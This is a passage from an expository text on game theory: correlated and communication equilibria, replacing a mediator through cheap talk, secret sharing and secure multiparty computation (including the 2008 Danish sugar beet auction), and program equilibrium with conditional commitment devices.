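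## Replacing a trusted centre by conversation among the participants

Everyone sees the losing bids at the end of the sealed-code auction, but some tasks need a centre that keeps secrets, such as a mediator who tells each player something different. Players can replace such a centre by talking among themselves if there are enough of them or they use cryptography.

### Private advice in the game of chicken

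Rosa and Carl drive straight at each other, and each can swerve or dare. Hubáček, Nielsen and Rosen, in *Limits on the Power of Cryptographic Cheap Talk*, give this game of chicken the following payoffs, with Rosa's first:

| | Carl: swerve | Carl: dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Rosa: swerve** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Rosa: dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In two of the Nash equilibria, one driver dares and the other swerves. In the third, each driver swerves with probability ⅔, which makes daring and swerving equally good, and each has an expected payoff of 4.67. An odd-or-even lottery between the first two equilibria gives each driver an expected payoff of only 4.5.

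A mediator can do better. Suppose it picks one of the three outcomes other than the crash, each with probability ⅓, and privately tells each driver what to do. If both obey, each expects (6 + 2 + 7)/3 = 5. They have good reason to obey:

- If Rosa hears "dare", she knows that Carl has heard "swerve". Daring gives her 7 and swerving 6.
- If Rosa hears "swerve", Carl is equally likely to have heard "swerve" or "dare". Swerving gives her ½ · 6 + ½ · 2 = 4 and daring ½ · 7 + ½ · 0 = 3.5.

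Robert Aumann introduced such arrangements in 1974 under the name of correlated equilibrium. Let p(a) be the probability that the mediator recommends the combination of actions a. Then p is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every recommendation aᵢ and every alternative a′ᵢ,

Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) ≥ Σ p(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over the other players' actions a₋ᵢ.

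The advice works only if it stays private. If the mediator announced "both swerve", each driver would expect the other to swerve and would dare. If Rosa alone could see both recommendations, she would dare whenever Carl had been told to swerve, and would average 5.33 to Carl's 3.67. In the original scheme, Rosa swerves when told to because Carl might dare.

The mediator can recommend "both swerve" more often, as long as a driver told to swerve does at least as well by obeying. If q is the probability of that recommendation and the other two are equally likely, this requires 6q + 2(1 − q)/2 ≥ 7q, so q can be at most ½. At q = ½, each driver's expected payoff is 5.25.

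| Arrangement | Each driver's expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Fair lottery over who dares | 4.5 |
| No talk, each randomises | 4.67 |
| Mediator, three outcomes equally likely | 5 |
| Mediator, both swerve half the time | 5.25 |
| Binding rule that both swerve | 6 |

When players have private information, the mediator can ask for it before making recommendations. Suppose each driver, with probability ½, doesn't mind looking timid and gets 7 from swerving whatever the other does. The mediator asks both drivers whether they mind. If only one minds, the mediator tells that driver to dare and the other to swerve. If neither minds, it tells both to swerve, and if both mind, it uses the original scheme. A driver who minds expects ½ · 7 + ½ · 5 = 6 from telling the truth and following the recommendation. Claiming not to mind gives that driver ½ · 6 + ½ · 2 = 4 from then swerving, or ½ · 7 = 3.5 from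 then daring. A driver who doesn't mind gets 7 by telling the truth and can't get more by lying.

This is a communication equilibrium, which Myerson and Françoise Forges defined in the 1980s. If μ(a | θ) is the probability of recommending a after the reports θ, then no player may gain by combining a false report θ′ᵢ with any plan δ for replacing the recommended action:

Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) μ(a | θ) uᵢ(a, θ) ≥ Σ p(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) μ(a | θ′ᵢ, θ₋ᵢ) uᵢ(δ(aᵢ), a₋ᵢ, θ).

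Here the sums run over the other players' types and all combinations of actions. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (2026) notes that, by the revelation principle, it is enough to consider mediators to whom all players report truthfully and whose recommendations they all follow. The mediator between the adviser and the decision-maker was a special case in which one player reported and the other acted.

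### Adding up numbers that nobody reveals

Rosa and Carl can't replace the mediator just by talking. After an open conversation, both have heard the same messages, so whatever they do next must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Talk can therefore only produce a lottery over Nash equilibria, and the best one that treats the drivers equally gives them 4.67 each. Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, finds that public talk can achieve more when players are limited in what they can say or understand and don't know each other's limits. In chicken, it can then reach every correlated equilibrium, because the two drivers may learn different things from the same sentence.

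The more general solution is secret sharing, which lets people calculate with numbers that none of them can see. Suppose Dora, Emil and Finn earn 20, 35 and 10 and want to know the total without revealing their own figures. Each splits their number into three pieces, choosing two at random between 0 and 99 and the third so that the pieces add up to the number, ignoring hundreds. Each keeps one piece and gives the others away:

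| | Dora holds | Emil holds | Finn holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dora's 20** | 71 | 4 | 45 |
| **Emil's 35** | 58 | 90 | 87 |
| **Finn's 10** | 16 | 62 | 32 |
| **Subtotal** | 45 | 56 | 64 |

Everyone announces the subtotal of the pieces they hold. The subtotals add up to 165, and dropping the hundred leaves 65, the correct total. Dora learns nothing from the random pieces she has seen, one of Emil's income and one of Finn's. She does learn that the two incomes add up to 45, but she could work that out from the total and her own income alone.

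This version fails if somebody announces a false subtotal. A better version hides each number in a line. To share 20 among four people, Dora could choose the line 20 + 13x and give each person one of its heights at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 33, 46, 59 and 72. (Real protocols use remainders here too, so that a single height reveals nothing.) Any two correct heights determine the line and therefore the 20. If one of the four people reports a false height, the other three points still fall on one line, so the others can identify the false point and ignore it. With only three people, any two points determine a line, so nobody can tell which point is false.

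People can add two hidden numbers by each adding the heights they hold. Multiplying them takes more work, because the product of two lines is a curve that takes three points to determine. Addition and multiplication are enough to compute any rule with finitely many possible inputs. Cryptographers call this secure multiparty computation.

### Drawing the advice without a mediator

Rosa and Carl can now ask two friends to help them. Each of the four secretly picks 0, 1 or 2 and shares it out in pieces. Let e be the remainder when the sum of the four numbers is divided by 3. One honest random choice is enough to make e random, and nobody sees it. The four then compute pieces of two further numbers:

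r = e(2 − e) and c = e(e − 1)/2.

The value r is 1 if e = 1 and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if e = 2 and 0 otherwise. Everyone sends their pieces of r to Rosa alone and their pieces of c to Carl alone. Rosa dares if r = 1, and Carl dares if c = 1. If e = 0, both swerve. Each driver learns only what the mediator would have told them.

Imre Bárány proved in 1992 that four or more players can reproduce any correlated equilibrium with rational probabilities by talking among themselves. In his protocol, the players secretly reorder a list of outcomes. Forges's "universal mechanism", published in 1990, also handles private information. Dodis, Halevi and Rabin point out in *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* that Bárány's method needs four people even when only two of them play the game, because the others help the two players hide information from each other.

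These were Nash equilibria of the conversation, so they could rest on threats that nobody would want to carry out. Dino Gerardi removed such threats in 2004, but needed five players. Laclau, Vida and Azacis (2024), in *Unmediated communication in games with (in)complete information*, brought the number back to four. In their starting protocol, every message after the first stage reaches its recipient from two senders, so a lie by one player can be detected. The players run eleven versions of the protocol side by side. One is the standard version. In six others, one pair of players send their messages to each other through the other two instead of communicating directly. In the last four, one player says nothing. If the standard version goes wrong, the players use the version in which the two players in dispute did not communicate directly. If that fails too, they work out who lied and use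 the version in which that player said nothing.

Earlier methods draw from a finite list of equally likely entries, so they can't produce an irrational probability such as √2/2 exactly. The protocol in *Achieving Irrational Correlated Equilibria without Mediator* (Wang, 2025) can do so with five or more players.

### Two players and a locked list

Dodis and colleagues showed how Rosa and Carl can manage without friends, if neither has enough computing power to break a code. Rosa and Carl use an encryption scheme that lets anyone change how an encrypted message looks without reading it or altering its content.

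1. Rosa lists the three pairs of recommendations in random order, encrypts every entry separately and sends the list to Carl.
2. Carl picks a pair, changes the appearance of Rosa's entry and sends that entry back.
3. Rosa decrypts it and learns what she should do, but can't tell which pair Carl picked.
4. Rosa opens all of Carl's entries, in the order she sent them, and Carl reads the one in his pair.

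If Carl reads "swerve", he has picked one of two pairs and doesn't know which, just as with the mediator. Rosa could cheat by sending three copies of "Rosa dares, Carl swerves". She must therefore use a zero-knowledge proof to show that her list is correct without revealing its order. Carl must similarly prove that the entry he returned came from the list.

Rosa learns her recommendation first, so she might quit at step 3 if she dislikes it. Cryptography can reveal that she has quit, but it can't prevent her from driving however she likes afterwards. Dodis and colleagues have Carl respond by forcing her payoff as low as he can. In chicken he dares, and she gets at most 2, while the recommendation to swerve was worth 4.

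Carl is happy to carry out this threat, since daring is his best choice if he expects Rosa to swerve. Not every game offers such a threat. Hubáček and colleagues prove that two players can replace a mediator by cryptographic talk without empty threats exactly when every recommendation is worth at least as much to its recipient as that player's worst Nash equilibrium. They construct games with four or more options per player in which this condition fails. On average, both players do better with the mediator's advice than in the only Nash equilibrium, but one possible recommendation is worth less to its recipient than that equilibrium, so a player who reads it would rather end the conversation.

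Hubáček and colleagues also compare the cryptography that different conversations require. A lottery over Nash equilibria needs only functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Achieving the full set of payoffs beyond such lotteries requires oblivious transfer, a stronger tool that lets a sender pass on one of several items without learning which one.

### How many people can cheat

Four players can cope with one liar, but two of them might collude. A strategy is k-resilient if no group of up to k players can make all its members better off by deviating together. *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators* (2023) gives an example in which each of n players picks 0 or 1. If at most one player picks 1, everyone gets 0. If two or more do, they get 1 each and all the others lose 1. Everyone picking 0 is a Nash equilibrium, but any two players can gain by switching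 to 1 together. Players can copy a mediator's scheme through conversation only if the scheme is k-resilient. The scheme that gave Rosa and Carl 5 is not 2-resilient, because two drivers who could plan together would both swerve and get 6.

The paper proves that n players can copy any k-resilient equilibrium without empty threats if n > 3k when messages arrive on time, or if n > 4k when messages may take arbitrarily long. The hard part of the proof is finding beliefs that justify each player's behaviour after something has gone wrong. The proof does this by having every group of up to k players believe that any false messages from outsiders went only to that group. The group then expects everyone else to carry on with correct information and sees nothing to gain from further cheating.

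Secret sharing helps explain both thresholds. To keep a number secret from k colluding players, its owner hides it on a curve that takes k + 1 points to determine, and gives each of the n players one point. Up to k of the points may be reported falsely, so the true curve passes through at least n − k of the reported points. If a second curve also passed through n − k of them, the two curves would share at least n − 2k points. They must be the same curve if n − 2k > k, which means n > 3k. When messages can be late, the players can't wait for the last k points, because those may never arrive. Up to k of the points that do arrive may still be false, so the same argument applies with n − k in place of n, which gives n > 4k.

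With seven players and k = 2, the first condition holds because 7 > 6, and the second fails because 7 < 8. If all seven points arrive on time and at most two are false, the true curve passes through at least five of them. Any curve through five of the points shares at least three with the true curve, which is enough to make them identical. If only five points have arrived and two are false, the true curve may pass through just three, and a different curve through three of the five could share only one point with it.

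Some participants may also be faulty or malicious, with unknown aims. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2018) requires the conversation to withstand up to k players who cheat for gain and up to t others who may do anything. The number of players needed depends on what else is available, such as a punishment, which lets the remaining players leave everyone worse off than in the equilibrium. "Small error" means that the conversation copies the mediator only approximately, and cheating may bring a tiny gain. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) derives the conditions that apply when messages may arrive late. The table's last column applies each condition to seven players with k = 2.

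| Messages | Condition | What it assumes | Faulty players allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | n > 3k + 3t | Private lines only | 0 |
| On time | n > 2k + 3t | Punishment, known payoffs | 0 |
| On time | n > 2k + 2t | Public broadcast, small error | 1 |
| On time | n > k + 3t | Cryptography, small error | 1 |
| On time | n > k + t | Cryptography, public keys, small error | 4 |
| Late | n > 4k + 4t | Private lines only | Fails even with 0 |
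| Late | n > 3k + 4t | Punishment, known payoffs | 0 |
| Late | n > 3k + 3t | Small error | 0 |
| Late | n > 2k + 3t | Punishment, known payoffs, small error | 0 |

Seven players, two of whom might collude, can therefore cope with late messages if they have a punishment or accept a small error. In case the conversation never finishes, each player leaves instructions, like a will, to carry out the punishment if the expected messages don't come.

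Abraham, Dolev and Halpern prove that the required number of players can't in general be lowered when messages arrive on time. Geffner and Halpern (2021) prove the same for the condition n > 4k + 4t in *Lower Bounds Implementing Mediators in Asynchronous Systems*. In each case, a smaller group can't reproduce at least one equilibrium, although it may still succeed in other games.

Relying on punishment also affects how long the conversation must be able to last. Elchanan Ben-Porath proposed a protocol for three players with a punishment and a fixed maximum number of rounds. Abraham and colleagues prove that no such protocol can work for all three-player games, because if the conversation has a known end, the punishment must stop deterring players at some point before that end. The players need a protocol that could in principle go on forever, though on average it ends after a constant number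 of rounds. For two players, even the average length must depend on the payoffs, so the two-player protocols that Amparo Urbano and José Vila had designed with cryptographic tools cannot be a general solution.

All these schemes still require some trust. The players need lines that nobody can tap and, under the least demanding condition, they also need a reliable register of who owns which public key. Abraham and colleagues accept the objection that this moves the trust elsewhere, but think that people on the internet may find a key register easier to trust and work with than a mediator.

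### Where the goal comes from

A mediator in these models has no payoffs of its own, so, as *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk* (2023) notes, it can never gain by departing from its instructions. The models also commit it in advance to a way of drawing recommendations. Conversation among the participants makes that commitment unnecessary. Each participant follows the protocol because they can't gain by deviating alone, so nobody has to promise to draw the outcomes fairly or keep them secret.

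The conversation doesn't give anyone the power to impose an outcome. Rosa is as free to ignore her recommendation as she was with the mediator, so every outcome must still satisfy the obedience condition. A binding rule could make both drivers swerve, giving them 6 each, but no conversation of this kind can raise their average payoff above 5.25, however many friends take part and however good the codes are.

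The goal does not come from the conversation either. In the two-player version, it is in the list that Rosa encrypts, and the protocol runs the same way for every list. If "both swerve" appears twice and each one-sided outcome once, the drivers get 5.25 each. If the list contains only "Rosa dares, Carl swerves", she gets 7 and he gets 2. A list with two copies of each one-sided outcome and one copy of "both dare" is also an equilibrium. A driver who hears "dare" then expects the other to swerve with probability ⅔, which is just enough to make daring worthwhile. With this list, the cars crash one time in five and each driver expects 3.6, less than without any talk.

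### When an interested party picks the mediator

The list may come from someone with a stake in the outcome, such as a platform or a diplomat. In *Informed communication equilibrium*, Koessler and Skreta (2026) study a principal who chooses a communication device after learning private information. A device is any rule that turns private reports into private recommendations, and the players can't communicate outside it.

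She can always choose a device that does nothing. This gives her a guarantee, and Koessler and Skreta prove that the guarantee is the only extra restriction. A communication equilibrium survives exactly when there is some belief about the principal's type, and some equilibrium of the game without communication under that belief, that gives no type of principal more than the device does:

U(t) ≥ U₀(t) for every type t,

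where U(t) is her payoff with the device and U₀(t) her payoff in that silent equilibrium. The condition is this simple because recommendations bind nobody. If she proposes an unexpected device, the players can ignore it and play the silent equilibrium.

When nobody has private information, the principal must get at least as much as in her worst Nash equilibrium. One of the paper's examples has a single Nash equilibrium, which gives her 4, and a correlated equilibrium that gives her 3. No principal would choose a device that leads to that correlated equilibrium. In chicken, the condition rules out no correlated equilibrium, because Rosa's worst Nash equilibrium gives her 2 and she can always secure 2 by swerving.

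With private information, the condition can rule out the device that is best for the principal on average. In another example, a promoter knows whether the state is 1 or 2, and the probability of state 1 is ¾. In state 1 she gets 3 if a certain customer adopts a new technology, and in state 2 she gets 1 if he doesn't. He wants to adopt only if state 2 is the more likely. Without communication he doesn't adopt, and her average payoff is 0.25. The best device has him adopt one time in three in state 1 and always in state 2. She then gets 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, an average of 0.75. (Two further customers keep her honest, because a false report would lead to combinations of choices that are costly for her.)

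She would gladly choose this device before learning the state. But if she chooses after learning that the state is 2, she prefers silence, which would give her 1. If the customer tried to deter her by treating silence as a sign of state 2 and adopting, a promoter in state 1 would choose silence too, and get 3 instead of 1. No belief about silence deters her in both states, so the device can't be sustained when she chooses after learning the state, and she is left with 0.25. Koessler and Skreta also show that any equilibrium she could reach by speaking publicly to the others can still be sustained, so she loses only devices that do something she couldn't do by talking.

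### Adding enforcement

Rosa and Carl could get 6 each if daring were penalised. In *On Cryptographic Cheap Talk with Smart Contracts*, Hubáček and Yeo have both players pay a deposit into a smart contract, which then publishes a recommendation for each. After the game, each player reports to the contract whether the other complied, and the contract destroys the deposit of any player reported for not complying. If the recommendation is always "both swerve", their formula gives a deposit of 2. A driver who dared would gain 1 but lose the deposit, so the recommendations no longer need to be secret. The contract can't observe how the players drive, so it relies on honest reports. A player gains nothing by making a false report but could threaten to make one, so the paper also examines extortion.

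*Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, by Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, describes a nationwide auction in Denmark in January 2008 that combined a secret calculation with enforceable contracts. Several thousand farmers grew sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only processor, under contracts that fixed how much each was entitled and required to deliver. The European Union had sharply cut its support, and the auction moved the contracts to the farms where growing beet was most profitable.

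Each farmer stated how much they would buy or sell at every possible price. The rule was to pick the price at which total supply came closest to total demand and carry out all trades at that price. *Trading Sugar Beet Quotas*, in ERCIM News, shows a calculation in which the closest match was at 199 kroner, where buyers wanted 2,349 tons and sellers offered 2,057. The organisers therefore also had to agree beforehand how to handle such a gap.

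Finding an auctioneer was harder than choosing the rule. A farmer's bids revealed how productive the farm was, and Danisco could have used that information when it renegotiated the contracts. But Danisco administered the contracts and held some of them as security for farmers' debts, so it couldn't be left out. Hiring a consultancy would have been expensive, and both sides would still have had to agree on how it should protect the data. In a survey, 78% of the farmers agreed that it was important to keep their bids confidential.

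Danisco, the growers' association and a research project therefore acted together as the auctioneer. About 1,200 farmers sent in encrypted bids, and each of the three computers could extract only its own pieces of them. The computers added up supply and demand the way Dora, Emil and Finn added their incomes. They compared the two totals at the middle price, moved to the half of the price range that had to contain the final price, and repeated this. With 1,000 possible prices, ten comparisons are enough. The results could be public, because anyone who knows the final price can work them out. Copenhagen Business School's *First-ever large-scale economic application of multi-party computation* (2008) reports that the computers processed some 2,400 bids without decrypting them and revealed only the price and the list of buyers and sellers.

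Three parties are too few to correct for even one liar, since n > 3k requires at least four. The organisers assumed that all three would follow the protocol and that no two would pool their pieces, which would have exposed the bids. Bogetoft and colleagues report that none of the three seriously suspected the others of sabotage. They mainly wanted to avoid holding sensitive data.

Rosa could ignore the recommendation she had helped to compute, but a farmer who had offered 50 tons at the final price had sold 50 tons, and Danisco administered the quantities in the contracts. The calculation set the price and kept the bids secret, and the contracts made the result binding. The goal of moving production to where it was most profitable came from the auction rule, and the three computers would have applied a rule that favoured Danisco in the same way. Encryption couldn't make the bids honest, just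 as sealed codes couldn't stop a supplier from understating its capacity.

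## Programs that can read each other's code

Contracts bound the Danish farmers to the auction's result. Two players can bind themselves without a contract or a designer if each hands the decision to a computer program and each program can read the other's code before it acts. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that this is enough for cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

### Cooperating with a copy

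In the earlier version of that game, which the partners could not solve by talking, each gets 7 if both work hard and 6 if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Now suppose each partner submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, work hard. Otherwise, shirk."

If both partners submit this program, the texts match and each partner gets 7. A partner who submits anything else faces a program that shirks, and so gets at most 6. Neither gains by switching, so the two programs form a program equilibrium, which is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs instead of actions. This construction uses John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file other programs can read. In *Program equilibrium*, van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge (2013) trace the concept to a 1988 article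 by Howard.

The same method supports many other outcomes. Working hard costs a partner 1 and gives the other partner 2. Suppose the programs have the first partner always work hard and the second do so with probability 0.6, and shirk if the texts differ. The first partner gets 6 − 1 + 1.2 = 6.2 and the second gets 6 − 0.6 + 2 = 7.4. Both get more than 6, so neither wants to deviate. Tennenholtz proves that in any game, programs can sustain whatever payoffs the players can reach by choosing independently, as long as each player i gets at least

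vᵢ = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of uᵢ),

which is the lowest payoff the others can force on player i. Here it is 6. Two programs that always shirk are also an equilibrium, so readable code makes cooperation possible without guaranteeing it.

Tennenholtz's computer has no goal and only runs the programs, but the model assumes that each partner does what their own program selects. If a partner could read the answer "work hard" and then shirk, the partners would be playing the original game again.

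### Programs that look past the text

Exact matching is fragile. If one partner's program has an extra space, the texts differ and both partners shirk, although both programs were meant to cooperate. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that responds to what the other program does. With a small probability ε, it works hard unconditionally. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. Suppose both partners use such a program with ε = 0.05. Each simulation starts another until one program works hard unconditionally, on average the twentieth in the chain. Every earlier program then copies that choice, so both partners work hard. Against a program that always shirks, Oesterheld's program works hard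 only 5% of the time, so the shirker's expected payoff is 6.1, compared with 7 for a program that always works hard, whatever its code.

A program can instead search for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will work hard against it, then work hard if it finds one and shirk if it doesn't. Nobody can exploit this program if the proof system proves only true statements. But it is less obvious what two such programs do against each other, since each works hard only if it can prove that the other will.

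Andrew Critch and colleagues found that both programs work hard if the limit on proof length is high enough, as Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) recount in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem, a result in logic which states that if a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can also prove X. Let X be "both programs work hard". If there is a short enough proof of X, both programs will find it and work hard, which makes X true. The system can prove this conditional, so it can also prove X.

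All these methods need a clear enough view of the other program. If the programs can't distinguish the copy-matching program from one that always shirks, the matching program must treat both alike. If it works hard with both, a partner can switch to always shirking and get 8, so cooperation fails. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much each program learns about the other. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

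### Promises that respond to promises

Programs, contracts and agents with fixed instructions are all kinds of conditional commitment. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai and colleagues (2010) call them commitment devices and warn that such promises can be circular. Suppose two shops each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No pair of prices fits both promises, because each price would have to be $50 below the other. If each shop instead promises to undercut the competitor's advertised price by $50, both charge $450. Kalai and colleagues therefore let a device respond to the other player's device rather than to the action it produces.

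In one example, a divorcing couple faces a prisoner's dilemma, and each spouse can hire a tough lawyer or a flexible one. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the other spouse does. Neither spouse has to hire a lawyer, and a spouse without one can still choose either action privately.

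Kalai and colleagues prove that devices can do more than Tennenholtz's programs if the players also randomise jointly. Suppose two players can each fight for a prize or give it up. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both fight, they get 2 each, and if both give up, they get nothing. If they randomise independently, the highest equal payoff they can get is 3.125 each on average. A fair lottery over who fights would give them an average of 5 each.

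Each player submits the name of a lottery, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. If the names match, the devices add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. The first player gets the prize if the result is below ½, and the second gets it otherwise. If the names differ, each device uses its fallback, which is to fight, so a player who names a different lottery gets at most 2.

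This resembles the odd-or-even lottery that let Pat and Chris choose where to meet, but they needed no enforcement because each wanted to go where the other was going. Here the loser would rather fight and get 2 than give up and get nothing, so the lottery works only with a binding device.

The players also have to name the same lottery. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office with a large stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect the buyer and seller to choose a contract through cheap talk, and signing it then binds them to the outcome.

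Kalai and colleagues also ask who supplies the devices. An outsider who supplies them acts as a designer, and could choose to offer only devices that lead to efficient or fair outcomes. In *Commitment Design*, Xiong (2018) treats the choice of devices as a design problem alongside mechanism design, and proves that a suitable protocol can always achieve an efficient outcome.

### Evidence shown only on conditions

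The choice of a device can convey private information. In another example from Kalai and colleagues, a treasure is equally likely to be in any of three places, and digging it up takes two people. One player lives at the first place and the other at the second, and each knows whether the treasure is at their own place. They can't talk, and without devices they find the treasure at most two-thirds of the time.

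With devices, the players always find the treasure. A player who has it at home submits a "stubborn" device, which stays there. A player without the treasure at home submits a "flexible" device, which goes to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn and to the third place if the other device is also flexible.

These two players have no reason to mislead each other. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (Forges, 2013) proves that when players do have such a reason, conditional commitments alone can sustain only incentive compatible outcomes. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) removes this limit by letting devices also show evidence.

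In the main example, two countries, here called North and South, dispute a territory. North offers South a share, and they go to war if South refuses. Suppose the whole territory is worth 1 and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. South's army is strong with probability 0.2. A strong army would win the war with probability 0.7, and a weak one with probability 0.3. Only South knows whether its army is strong.

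North's best offer is 0.2. A weak South accepts, because a war is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it, but a strong South expects 0.6 from a war and fights. South could let inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also find a weak point in its defences. North would then offer a strong South 0.6 and attack the weak point anyway. If that attack lowers South's payoff by 0.15, a strong South is better off fighting than letting the inspectors in.

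A conditional device solves the problem. South's device admits the inspectors only if North's device commits North to giving South a share equal to its chance of winning and to not exploiting the weak point. A strong South then gets 0.7, a weak one gets 0.3, and there is no war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general result under these assumptions:

- The players agree on how likely each combination of types is.
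- A player can show their true type or hide it, but can't fake it.
- Each device can make both its action and its disclosure depend on the other devices.
- All the devices can use the same random signal.

The players can then sustain any feasible payoffs that every type of every player prefers to punishment. Let xⱼ(θⱼ) be the payoff of player j with type θⱼ, and let τ₋ⱼ be a punishment by the other players, which may depend on their own types. The condition is

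xⱼ(θⱼ) ≥ max over aⱼ of E[uⱼ((aⱼ, τ₋ⱼ(θ₋ⱼ)), θ) | θⱼ] for every type θⱼ.

In the proof, every player has a device that discloses their type and plays its part if all the other devices are the agreed ones. If one player submits a different device, the others carry out the punishment. They share their types with each other but not with that player, who might be able to use the information to avoid some of the harm.

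This condition does not include incentive compatibility. Under a rule that relied on unverified reports, a weak South would claim to be strong and get 0.7. A rule that always kept the peace could prevent this only by giving South the same share whatever it reported. A strong South needs at least 0.6, which leaves North at most 0.4, but North would get 0.52 on average by always fighting. So no rule based on reports alone can always keep the peace and be acceptable to both sides.

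The improvement comes from the evidence, so a designer whose mechanism included inspectors could achieve it too. Someone must still promise how they will use the information, as the designer does in a direct mechanism. Here North must make that promise, even though it would like to attack once it knows where the weak point is. If the inspectors could assess the army without seeing the weak point, a strong South would invite them unconditionally, so refusing would reveal that South was weak.

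*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, uses Oesterheld's idea to build the devices as programs. If each program cooperates unconditionally with 1% probability, a player can gain at most about 2% of the largest possible payoff by deviating. The programs must be unable to detect whether they are running in a simulation, since otherwise a program could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game.

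DiGiovanni and Clifton also identify two practical obstacles. A player must show that the published code really controls their behaviour, and the code may reveal the private information. They suggest placing copies of the programs in a secure box, where the copies can read each other in full but can output only their decisions and any information they have agreed to disclose.

### Two standards of fairness

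The theorem allows many agreements between North and South. Giving South its chance of winning is one. Another gives it 0.1 less, which is what it would expect from a war. The average payoffs are:

| | North | South | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No devices** | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.96 |
| **South gets its chance of winning** | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| **South gets 0.1 less** | 0.72 | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| **Each side insists on its own agreement** | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.80 |

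The first agreement leaves North worse off than it would be with no devices, but it is an equilibrium because South's device will start war if North submits anything else. If each side submits the device for the agreement it prefers, the devices don't match and war is certain. The two countries together then get less than they would without any commitments. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that the players still have to coordinate on one of several arguably fair outcomes. The players may not have a shared norm to rely on, as couples choosing where to meet might, because different authors may write different norms into their programs.

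*To Boldly Code* (2024) is an illustrative story by StrivingForLegibility about how such programs might still reach a deal. It contains no proof and leaves out most of the calculations. Alice and Bob each write a program to act for them and give it their own social choice rule. The programs can't exchange messages, so each simulates a negotiation between the two. Bob's program will join a plan only if Alice's has supplied all the relevant information, will do its part, and has agreed to terms that are fair by Bob's rule.

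In the story, Bob's rule somewhat favours Bob, like a split of $100 that leaves Alice $48. Alice's program limits Bob to what he allows her, so he would have got $50 if he had allowed her $50. Each program also subtracts a small penalty because the other's standard differs from its own, so both end up with $47.98. Their total is $95.96, about 4% less than the $100 available.

The penalty is meant to give each side a reason to move towards a common standard. Bob already has such a reason without it, since adopting an equal split would raise his payoff from $48 to $50. The penalty matters more for Alice, who would otherwise get $48 whether she accepted Bob's standard or held to her own. The penalty means that refusing costs her two cents.

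Neither program is a best response to the other, so the two are not a program equilibrium in Tennenholtz's sense. Alice would do better against Bob's program with one that accepted his standard and took the $48, and Bob would do better against hers with one that allowed her $50. Alice and Bob wrote their programs without knowing each other's standards, and built them to accept a loss rather than reward a standard they consider unfair. A program that always chose the best response would have to accept almost any offer, and an opponent who could read it would offer almost nothing.

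The loss grows as the standards move apart. In a discussion under a companion post, *Incorporating Justice Theory into Decision Theory*, the same writer considers two people who each demand $60 of $100. If the second refuses anything less, both get nothing. Under a rule credited to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, the second instead accepts the remaining $40 with a probability just under 40/60. On average, the first then gets slightly less than $40 and the second slightly less than $26.67. The first gains nothing by demanding $60, because a demand for $40 would have been accepted for certain, but about a third of the money is still lost on average.

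### A race to publish first

Tennenholtz's players submit their programs at the same time. If one of the two partners can publish first, that partner can choose the outcome. Suppose the first partner's program works hard with probability 0.6 if the other program always works hard, and shirks against any other program. After reading it, the second partner can get 6.2 by always working hard, or at most 6 by doing anything else. The second partner therefore always works hard, and the first gets 7.4 instead of the 7 that equal effort would bring. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces this use of irreversible commitment as a threat to Thomas Schelling's work on bargaining in 1956.

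Both partners now have a reason to publish before reading the other's program. If both make the same demand, neither program always works hard, so both shirk and get 6 each, which is no more than they would get without the ability to make binding promises.

Alice's kind of program is meant to make such demands pointless. If Bob's program left her $1 of the $100, hers would limit him to about $1 too. But this deters Bob only if he knows about it before he finalizes his own program. A commenter on the companion post objects that letting the responder commit first only reverses the positions, and that the examples leave out power. The writer agrees that if Alice alone decides how to split the $100 and Bob must take what he gets, a selfish Alice keeps everything. Bob can't prevent this by writing a standard of fairness into his program, because he has nothing to withhold.

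## Lawmakers whose words bind only if others act on them

In most of the cases so far, something outside the example held the designer to a rule. Rayco pays Sally because a court would otherwise make it pay, and the Danish farmers traded at the computed price because their contracts obliged them to. But the judge who hears Sally's case and the bailiff who collects her money also choose what to do, so the law holds Rayco to its promise only if they apply it.

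### Moves that the rules leave out

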